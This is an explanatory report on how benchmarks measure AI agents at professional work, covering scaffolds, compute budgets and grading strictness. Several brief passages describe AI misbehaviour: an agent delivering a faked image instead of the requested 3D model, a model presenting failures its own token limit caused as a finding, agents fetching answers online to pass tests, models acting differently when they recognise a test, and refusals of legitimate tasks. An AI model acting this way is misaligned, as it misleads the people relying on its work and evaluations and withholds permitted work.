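In GDPval, the model gets complete instructions and submits its work once, without communicating with anyone. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified. A paralegal's instructions are often much vaguer, such as "draft something like the letter we sent in March".

Patwardhan and colleagues also gave GPT-5 shorter requests, cut to 42% of their original length on average, that left out details such as where to find certain data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. It couldn't ask anyone for that context, as an employee could have asked a colleague. Newer models may cope better, but this experiment covered only GPT-5.

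GDPval also doesn't test whether a model can revise its work after feedback. A lawyer, for example, reads a paralegal's draft, asks for changes and expects the next version to include them without new mistakes. The test excludes tasks that need much unwritten knowledge, personal data, a firm's own software or communication with other people, and in some jobs these tasks take up most of the week.

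The formula also leaves out the cost of rare disasters. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or about 1.8% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, meaning that using them could, for example, give a patient the wrong diagnosis. If reviewers caught nine out of ten of these, about one deliverable in 550 would still cause a disaster. GPT-5 saves about $54 a task, so an average loss of $30,000 per disaster would cancel the savings. Sending a privileged document to the other side could easily cost a law firm more than that. GDPval did not measure how often professionals also cause disasters, so it can't show whether the model is more dangerous than they are.

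These omissions help explain why a more realistic test had such a different result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Both models in the title are newer than GPT-5.5.

Scores depend on the standard as well as the tasks. GDPval measures whether a file is at least as good as one professional's attempt, which may itself have faults. In other tests, a file passes only if it meets every requirement on a list, and scores are much lower. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met all the requirements in only 31% of attempts. Professionals might not score very highly by that standard either.

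### How little of the economy the tests cover

GDPval is one of the broadest tests of AI at work, but its gold set covers only 14% of the O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. Other benchmarks cover some of the rest, and Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* combines 29 of them to estimate how much. Mercor used a language model to match each prompt, or test question, to the O*NET tasks it resembles, and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

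By this measure, benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Of the 923 occupations in O*NET, 208 (23%) have at least one covered task. This percentage overstates the coverage, because an occupation has about 20 tasks on average and those 208 have only four or five covered tasks each. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
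|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Physical work, which benchmarks for software agents would not be expected to include, accounts for much but not all of the uncovered time. People can do about 37% of US jobs from home, and even if all the covered hours were in those jobs, benchmarks would cover only about a quarter of that work.

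Mercor warns that its figures are provisional and probably too low. The 29 benchmarks are only a sample, and Mercor limited the number for each job family so that software would not dominate. It also left out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, so some tasks that look untested may be ones AI does easily.

Benchmarks are more likely to cover occupations with a large total wage bill, perhaps because AI companies see a bigger market there. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but rarely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI. This makes it hard to forecast how AI will affect support staff, including paralegals who spend much of their time on filing and deadlines, because a high score on drafting contracts is weak evidence that a system can do that work.

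Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think tests shouldn't aim for broad coverage. They criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to find where the most expensive models are worth paying for. It is less useful for predicting job losses, since a cheap model that can do a clerk's routine work may replace more people than an expensive one that designs chips.

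## Tests on whole projects, workdays and jobs

In GDPval, a model gets complete instructions and produces one finished piece of work. Other tests use larger units of work: a freelance project that a client paid for, a day at a company with colleagues and interruptions, or the regular work of a research institute. Scores vary widely across these tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, gets 16% on one and 70% on another.

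### Freelance projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created the index together. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the freelancer's finished work. The fields include architecture, 3D design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

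Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six projects out of 240.

The best rate was much higher by mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder had reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only the 218 projects that evaluators had judged before the US government restricted access to the model. The earlier figure is 35 projects out of 218 and the later one is 38 out of 240, so evaluators probably judged the other 22 projects later and passed three.

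Better models account for only part of the increase. The Center also used better scaffolds for the newer models, and Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says the first round probably understated what models could do. But Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 when both were tested in the same round, though its budget was $150 a project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more.

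The Center's examples show how agents fail. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. None of the three Fable 5 projects the Center displays would pass as finished work.

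A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues breaks down the failures on the index, apparently from the first round. Work below professional standard made up 45.6% of failures, and incomplete or malformed deliveries another 35.7%. Failures may get harder to catch as agents improve, because a client notices a missing file at once but might not notice a faked picture.

The Center also found that agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased, whereas METR found that agents do worse on longer software tasks. Agents still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly, but they finish some art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. This pattern may partly come from mixing fields. If the longest projects are in fields where AI is strong, success could still fall with length within each field. Even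 so, the result is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 27-hour time horizon in software can do any 27-hour project.

The index is weak evidence about office work, since Epoch AI describes its contents as multimedia projects that take people several days. Rendering a ring, for example, has almost nothing in common with a paralegal's work. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 40.9% on the corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents, more than double its automation rate on the index's freelance projects.

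### Agents' Last Exam and GDPx

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built Agents' Last Exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. The assignments, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a manufacturing part, would take a person hours to weeks. An agent passes only if it delivers a complete and correct product.

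Published scores on this one test range from zero to 59%, and differences in the difficulty of the assignments explain much of that range. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of all the assignments but only 8.6% of the hardest ones. The average for all systems on the hardest assignments was 2.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, completed none of them.

The rest of the range comes from newer models and perhaps from better scaffolds. The 59% is OpenAI's figure for its own model, GPT-6 Astra, and may not be fully comparable with the Berkeley figures because OpenAI could have used a different set-up or scoring. If it is comparable, the best score more than doubled within months, and the July headline that agents fail three out of four real tasks was soon out of date.

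GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis's test of expensive specialist work, is harder. Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialised data companies to make its tasks, which cover 11 fields. When they released it on 1 November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

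Kan and colleagues made GDPx hard on purpose so that it would still separate the best models after several more releases, which partly explains the low scores. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are work that clients bought, so a score of 15.8% is a rough estimate of how much similar work AI could do. Most work in law or chip design is presumably easier than GDPx, so a score of 19.3% doesn't mean that AI can do a fifth of that work. The increase in November is more informative because the tasks stayed the same.

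### A working day among simulated colleagues

Employees rarely finish an assignment without interruption. ORGWorld tests whether agents can handle a full workday at a company. An agent works a simulated nine-hour day at each of 56 companies, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent has nine workplace systems, a company handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues.

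The agent has to answer routine requests as the handbook prescribes while working with colleagues on a project that involves several departments. New tasks and events can come up during the day. Software then checks for missed responsibilities and prohibited actions, and the agent fails the whole day if there is even one of either.

Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20% of the days. With only 56 days, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about 12 points either way, so its lead over Gemini could be partly luck.

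A pass rate of 69.6% is impressive for such a strict standard, but it would be a problem in a job. If each day carried the same independent risk of failure, an agent would get through a five-day week without failing only 16% of the time (0.696^5). It is hard to say how far this is from an ordinary employee, who also forgets things and sometimes breaks a rule. Employers care about how serious the failures are, but a single pass rate counts a late reply and a leaked document the same.

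The colleagues are also simpler than real ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a paper on another test with simulated colleagues, notes that the colleagues in ORGWorld follow scripts its designers wrote. Scripts make the test fair, because every model meets the same people, but real colleagues misunderstand questions and change their minds in ways no script anticipates. Each test also lasts only one day, so it cannot show whether an agent would improve at the job over several months.

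### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI used its own workplace instead of simulating one. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand his job over to AI agents. The method, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, is to choose tasks that people do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as AI improves. The agents failed all of Ho's tasks, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

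In October Epoch extended this into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- researching AI data centres
- designing research projects

Each of the six models received about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch marked the work against a rubric that listed each requirement an employee's work would have to meet.

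Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. The best models did well on coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, but did worse when they had to judge what was important. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clear tasks.

In the graphic design task, for example, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style, but it crammed so much information into its chart that the chart no longer communicated anything well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. A new designer would probably have worked out from the examples that Epoch leaves things out, although nobody had written that rule down.

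In research design, the models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In its pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit that cut off 22% of the runs, because models that reason before answering use up tokens as they do so. Astra then presented the resulting failures as a finding. If the models under test would get 80% of the questions right when allowed to finish, this one mistake would lower their measured score to about 62% (0.78 × 0.80).

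This mistake shows why Epoch would reject work that meets 65% of its requirements. If the rubric for the experiment had 20 items, such as a clear question, working code, a sensible sample and readable charts, the model might fail three of them because of the wrong limit and still score 85%. But the main conclusion would be false, and a colleague who relied on it would be worse off than with no report. To find the mistake, the colleague would have to understand the experiment nearly as well as the person who should have designed it.

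Epoch has handed one task, basic charts, over to AI. If it had kept that task in the test as a twelfth, with a score of 100%, the average would have been about 68% rather than 65%. The difference is small, but it will grow if Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI masters. The test would then contain only work that AI cannot yet do, and its average could stay at 65% even as AI automated many tasks.

The results should also be read with caution because eleven tasks at one small institute are a narrow sample and Epoch set the standard for its own staff's jobs. As in GDPval, the models could not revise their work after feedback, so the work that fell short includes both hopeless attempts and drafts that needed one more round of revision.

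None of the six models that Hong tested in November met Epoch's standard either, although they included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So the best results on ordinary benchmarks were not enough for this work. Models may still have improved in the month between the tests, because a model can improve a great deal without reaching the standard.

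### Why the scores are so far apart

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows the effect of marking more clearly. It gives agents 50 tax assignments, with a median of 30 files each. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the rubric's requirements. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on 10.8% of attempts. Like Mercor, Surge AI sells training data and has a commercial interest in low scores.

The table compares scores for three versions of Claude Fable.

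| Model | Test | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
| Fable 5 | APEX-Agents, corporate law | 40.9% | Tasks completed at the first attempt |
| Fable 5.1 | Epoch Automation Reports | 65% | Requirements met |
| Fable 5.1 | DAYJOB: Tax | 9.6% | Attempts that meet at least 95% of requirements |
| Fable 5.2 | ORGWorld | 69.6% | Days with every duty done and no prohibited action |
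| Fable 5.2 | GDPx | 16.4% | Depends on the field; all-or-nothing in law and finance |

Much of the gap between 65% and 9.6% for Fable 5.1 probably comes from how the work was marked. Suppose every piece of work has 20 requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. The next table shows how often its work would pass under stricter rules.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Work that meets at least 19 of 20 | Work that meets all 20 |
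|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 7% | 1% |
| 90% | 39% | 12% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% |
| 98% | 94% | 67% |

A model that met 82% of the requirements would pass about 10% of the time under Surge AI's rule, which is close to the best models' results. The same work could score 82% on one test and 10% on another. In practice, a model's mistakes cluster in the tasks that are hard for it, so more of its work is perfect than the table implies, but the two kinds of marking still give very different scores.

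Partial marks reveal progress that an all-or-nothing score would miss, but an all-or-nothing score is closer to what an employer needs to know. One of Surge AI's assignments shows how much a single requirement can matter. A client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. GPT-6 Astra correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but in five attempts it never mentioned that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned this every time.

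The choice of grader also changes the score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to grade its freelance projects and adjusted it to match human evaluators' results for four earlier models. On newer models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so an AI judge can be good enough for comparing models even when the automation rates it reports are far too high.

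The Center's explanation is that checking a project requires the same skills as doing it. To find out that GPT-5.5 had faked its picture of the bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect the shape. Current agents use such software poorly. If that is right, employers face the same difficulty when they use one agent to check another's work.

ORGWorld avoids the problem by having ordinary software check the results, as does AutomationBench, a test of office workflows in areas such as sales and finance. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a program compares the final state of the records, inboxes and calendars with fixed criteria. This method is cheap and consistent, but it works only if the designers can specify a correct result in advance. They can do that for a calendar entry but not for a persuasive letter, so such tests favour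 work that is easy to define.

Some failures on these tests are refusals. Developers put safety classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, around their strongest models, and these can block legitimate tasks in cybersecurity or biology. Kan and colleagues think this lowers the scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPx. They published a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended) and gives partial marks. As an extreme example, suppose all 11 fields counted equally and a model refused every task in those three. It would need to average 26.5% in the other eight to score 19.3% overall.

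Zapier handles refusals differently. When a classifier affects a step of Fable 5.1's work, the weaker Claude Opus 5 completes it, and the score covers both models. This suits a company deciding what to buy now, since customers get the classifier along with the model. For a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030, it makes more sense to exclude refusals, because a developer can change a classifier much faster than it can train a more capable model.

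### What a rise from 65% to 100% would do

Hong and colleagues argue that AI affects the economy in steps. When a model meets 65% of a task's requirements, a person still has to check its work and correct the mistakes. Once it meets 100%, people hand the task over. This could explain why models have improved so much on benchmarks without a comparable effect on the economy. It also implies that the effect could grow quickly once models are close to meeting all the requirements of many tasks.

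The arithmetic of rubrics supports the idea of a sudden change. In the example with 20 requirements, raising the success rate on each one from 65% to 80% leaves the share of perfect work at about 1% or less. Raising it from 90% to 98% increases that share from 12% to 67%. An employer who looked only at finished work would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a large one within a year or so, even if the model had improved steadily.

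But the savings can start well before 100%. Suppose a paralegal needs five hours to write a legal memo, and checking an AI draft takes one hour. The correction times in the table are invented. At 65%, corrections take three hours because the missing parts are the hard ones.

| Requirements the draft meets | Checking | Corrections | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
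| 90% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 100%, but the firm still checks | 1 hour | None | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 100%, and the firm trusts it | None | None | None | 5 hours |

Most of the saving in this example comes while a person is still involved, so AI is augmenting the work rather than automating it. A firm with many memos could need fewer paralegals long before it fully automated the task. But if checking took two hours instead of one, the draft that met 65% would save nothing, and the firm would have no reason to use AI until it improved. The threshold argument is therefore strongest for work that is slow to check, such as Astra's experiment.

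Epoch uses Fable 5.1 to make charts even though it sometimes fails, presumably because anyone on staff can spot a bad chart in seconds. The success rate needed to hand over a task can therefore be below 100% if mistakes are obvious and do little harm. It is higher for legal or tax work, where a firm would want the model to meet every requirement on nearly every attempt. If two-thirds of the memos were perfect but the firm couldn't tell which ones, a paralegal would still have to check them all.

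Even if AI takes over each task suddenly, a whole job probably changes more gradually, because its tasks reach their thresholds at different times. Epoch AI, for example, has partly automated its charts, while people still do the other 11 tasks. It expects that high scores on tests of this kind would mean that people delegate work to AI, as programmers now do with coding agents, not that whole professions are automated. The tests use well-defined tasks, and at work someone has to define the tasks first.

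A perfect score also shows only that the model met the requirements someone thought to put in the rubric. Tax experts knew about Anna's deadline and included it. Nobody writes a rubric for each real client, so a firm that used a model to give tax advice would depend on it to notice such a deadline on its own.

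## How tools, computing budget and instructions change what a model can do

Fable 5.1 scored 65% on Epoch AI's own work with one attempt and the briefing a new employee would get. It would probably have scored differently with a second attempt, a better briefing or a tighter token limit. A test score therefore means little unless you know how much elicitation, or effort to get the model's best performance, went into it.

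### One model, 63% or 99.9%

The clearest recent example is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. ARC Prize ran the model in two scaffolds (also called harnesses). The standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

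| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard scaffold, the effort setting changes the score by 45 points. With the adapter, the setting makes little difference, presumably because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again at every move. Even the most expensive adapter run, at $23,457, cost less than the cheapest standard run, at $26,098.

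OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the higher score is a better guide to how the model performs in those products. A firm whose own software discards the model's reasoning may get results closer to the lower score.

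Comparisons between models can be misleading for the same reason. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. Astra's score comes from the improved settings, as a footnote explains, while Sol's comes from the official scaffold. The 92-point gap therefore reflects both a new model and a new set-up. When both models use the official scaffold, the gap is about 55 points, which is still very large.

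### Instructions

Better instructions are the easiest way to improve a model's work, since they only have to be written once. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert every finished file into images, look at them, and fix anything cut off or overlapping. The share of runs in which the model inspected its files rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Graders preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often.

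Telling the model to look at its slides cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors only from 86% to 64%, so the instruction was often not enough. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and an older model, o3, did better with more reasoning effort. They also improved the scaffold by letting GPT-5 fetch files from the web and having a second copy of it choose the best of four attempts.

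Leaving out context has the opposite effect, as the drop in GPT-5's results with shortened GDPval requests showed.

### Tools and scaffolds

The first few tools make a big difference, since a model can't correct a spreadsheet it can't open. Evidence conflicts on how much difference tools make beyond those. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that need web browsing and files. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 points, or by 14 if runs lost to a software fault count as failures. It changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by only 6 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar case from software, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

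However, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, suspected that some published differences between scaffolds were due to chance. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on software tasks, then repeated the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning an unchanged set-up. On a larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool, differed by 0.2 points on average across four models. METR (2026) likewise found that neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly lengthened the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 compared with METR's own simpler scaffolds.

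These results are compatible if scaffolds matter mainly when they remove something the model needs. The standard ARC scaffold discarded Astra's reasoning. In Liu and Han's tests, one open-weight model scored 8 to 9 points lower in a scaffold called OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. Starace switched reasoning off for every model, so the scaffolds with a separate planning step may have replaced reasoning that the models would normally do themselves.

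The choice of scaffold affects cost more dependably. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold tested. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations and found that the best scaffold depends on the model and the task, so a firm cannot assume that the model developer's own scaffold is best.

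### Longer work on one attempt

A model can also use more inference compute, the computing power for running it, on a single attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised token budgets far above the usual limits. The last column below shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

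| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

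The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because its budget rose by only a third. The mathematics result is rough because it comes from twelve problems and varied a lot between models.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises scores on its cybersecurity tasks by about the same number of points. At 3.5 points per doubling, gaining ten points takes about seven times as many tokens, and gaining twenty takes about fifty times as many.

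Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million also lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Part of this gain comes from letting agents finish. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore suggests measuring an agent's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. By that measure, an agent that uses fifty times as many tokens on a task that takes a person fifty times as long has not become less efficient.

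Extra tokens help most where the agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In paralegal work, a validator may reject a court form with a missing field, but no program can check whether a letter to a witness will cause offence.

Even with good checks, an agent can stop making progress. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents that had to improve other AI models. On grade-school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one. In a two-week coding contest described on the blog joyemang33, agents stopped improving within 24 hours, while the best people kept improving until the end.

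### Several attempts, and somebody to choose

A firm can split its computing budget for a task across ten short attempts instead of using it all on one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models gained less from the split, and a few did worse, because they make better use of one long attempt.

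Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. If ten drafts of a legal memo give three different filing deadlines, the firm still has to look up the deadline. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps to know which answers are right by letting models resubmit answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. Even the 9.3-point gain is overstated, because it counts correct answers that the model later abandoned. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

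A model can choose among several drafts, as in the GDPval experiment, but the extra attempts are wasted if it can't tell which drafts are better.

### Teams of agents

Large teams of agents have produced some of the most impressive results of 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days in September to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which has 13 million lines of code. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had done the same with general tools and a shared database. They took 30 hours, about a ninth of the time of the first run, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first run used dozens of agents and an older model, so the size of the team explains only part of the speed-up.

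This project suited a team of agents unusually well because the proof divides into thousands of smaller theorems and a program checks each one, so one agent's mistake cannot go unnoticed and spoil another's work. Without such checks, teams can make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found across 260 set-ups that splitting a fixed budget between agents leaves each with too little for complicated tool use, and that unchecked errors spread. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent usually matches or beats a team given the same number of thinking tokens.

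The main advantage of a team of agents is speed, along with a bigger total computing budget. In a law firm, a team could get through 10,000 documents overnight, but it would help less with a legal memo, in which each section depends on the one before. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that agents work together efficiently when one calls another like a tool, but have trouble working as long-lived colleagues with no clear hierarchy.

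### Training for the kind of task

The last method changes the model itself by training it further on tasks like the ones customers want done. OpenAI did this when it gave Astra targeted training for professional work. This method has worked best in coding, where the model's work is easy to score.

The gain may not carry over to other conditions. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records of work in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A firm whose software differs from the developer's training environment could also lose some of the gain.

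### What else moves a score

A model may score higher on a test if it saw the problems in training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the models had seen these flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so familiarity may account for only part of the drops.

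Agents can also raise their scores by finding the answer instead of working it out. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents fetched the official repair from the internet in 71% of the trials with two families of models, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' web access. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which also raises scores, though only slightly when the settings give similar results.

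Refusals lower a model's scores. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker safety classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but that the newer model itself refuses tasks the older model's classifiers blocked. They think Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads in biology on GDPx probably because its rivals refuse more.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would at work, which could raise or lower its score. It might take more care because the work will be graded, or stop early because no real client will use the result. A model can also treat a test as real work. METR noticed that GPT-5, running in Codex, often ended a fully automated test by offering further help to a user who did not exist.

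### How forecasters misread scores

A forecaster who relies on scores from tests that don't bring out a model's full ability will underestimate what firms get after a year of product work. In July, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3%, which had looked like a limit on the model. Many tests also give AI much less effort than a person would put in. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers on the blog joelbkr, mentions a test of machine-learning tasks that would each take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while agents spend a few dollars at most. The post suggests letting an agent continue until it stops improving or has cost more than a person would.

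It is also a mistake to treat a score achieved with expert setup and heavy computing as what an ordinary firm gets today. Latent Space's testers, who called Astra a fully capable AI engineer, are experts in this kind of work. They used more than 20 billion tokens and often ran 20 to 50 agents at once. A small law firm has a subscription and a busy lawyer who types two sentences, but nobody to build a scaffold around the model.

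Two scores for each model would help employment forecasters. The score from a standard product with ordinary instructions is the better guide to this year's hiring, while the score from the best set-up that still costs less than the worker is more useful for forecasting next year's. Few test developers publish both, which is one reason people looking at the same model disagree so much about its effect on jobs.

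### Would better scaffolds be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the term "unhobbling" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that obvious handicaps kept models from using much of their raw ability. They could not think for long, use a computer properly or learn the background to a job. He thought removing these handicaps would turn chatbots into drop-in remote workers, perhaps by 2027. He also expected models to get larger, and he counted some extra training as unhobbling, so his claim is more limited than the claim that today's models could already replace workers if firms built the right software around them.

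*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement as enhancing an already trained model. If a model trained with an amount *C* performs as well, once enhanced, as an ordinary model trained with *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

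| Method | Equivalent increase in training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 times | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 times | 10 times |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes, in coding | More than 10 times | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions, in mathematics | More than 26 times | 200 times |

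Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments, each on particular tests, and had little confidence in any single figure. The figures also describe older models. Developers now train models to reason and use tools before release, so a forecaster cannot add the same gains to a 2026 model.

The best recent evidence for unhobbling is the adapter result and the longer time horizons that AISI got from bigger computing budgets. In both cases, the model's measured ability rose a great deal although the model itself stayed the same. But the adapter's gain came partly from training. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the adapter restored the conditions Astra had been trained for.

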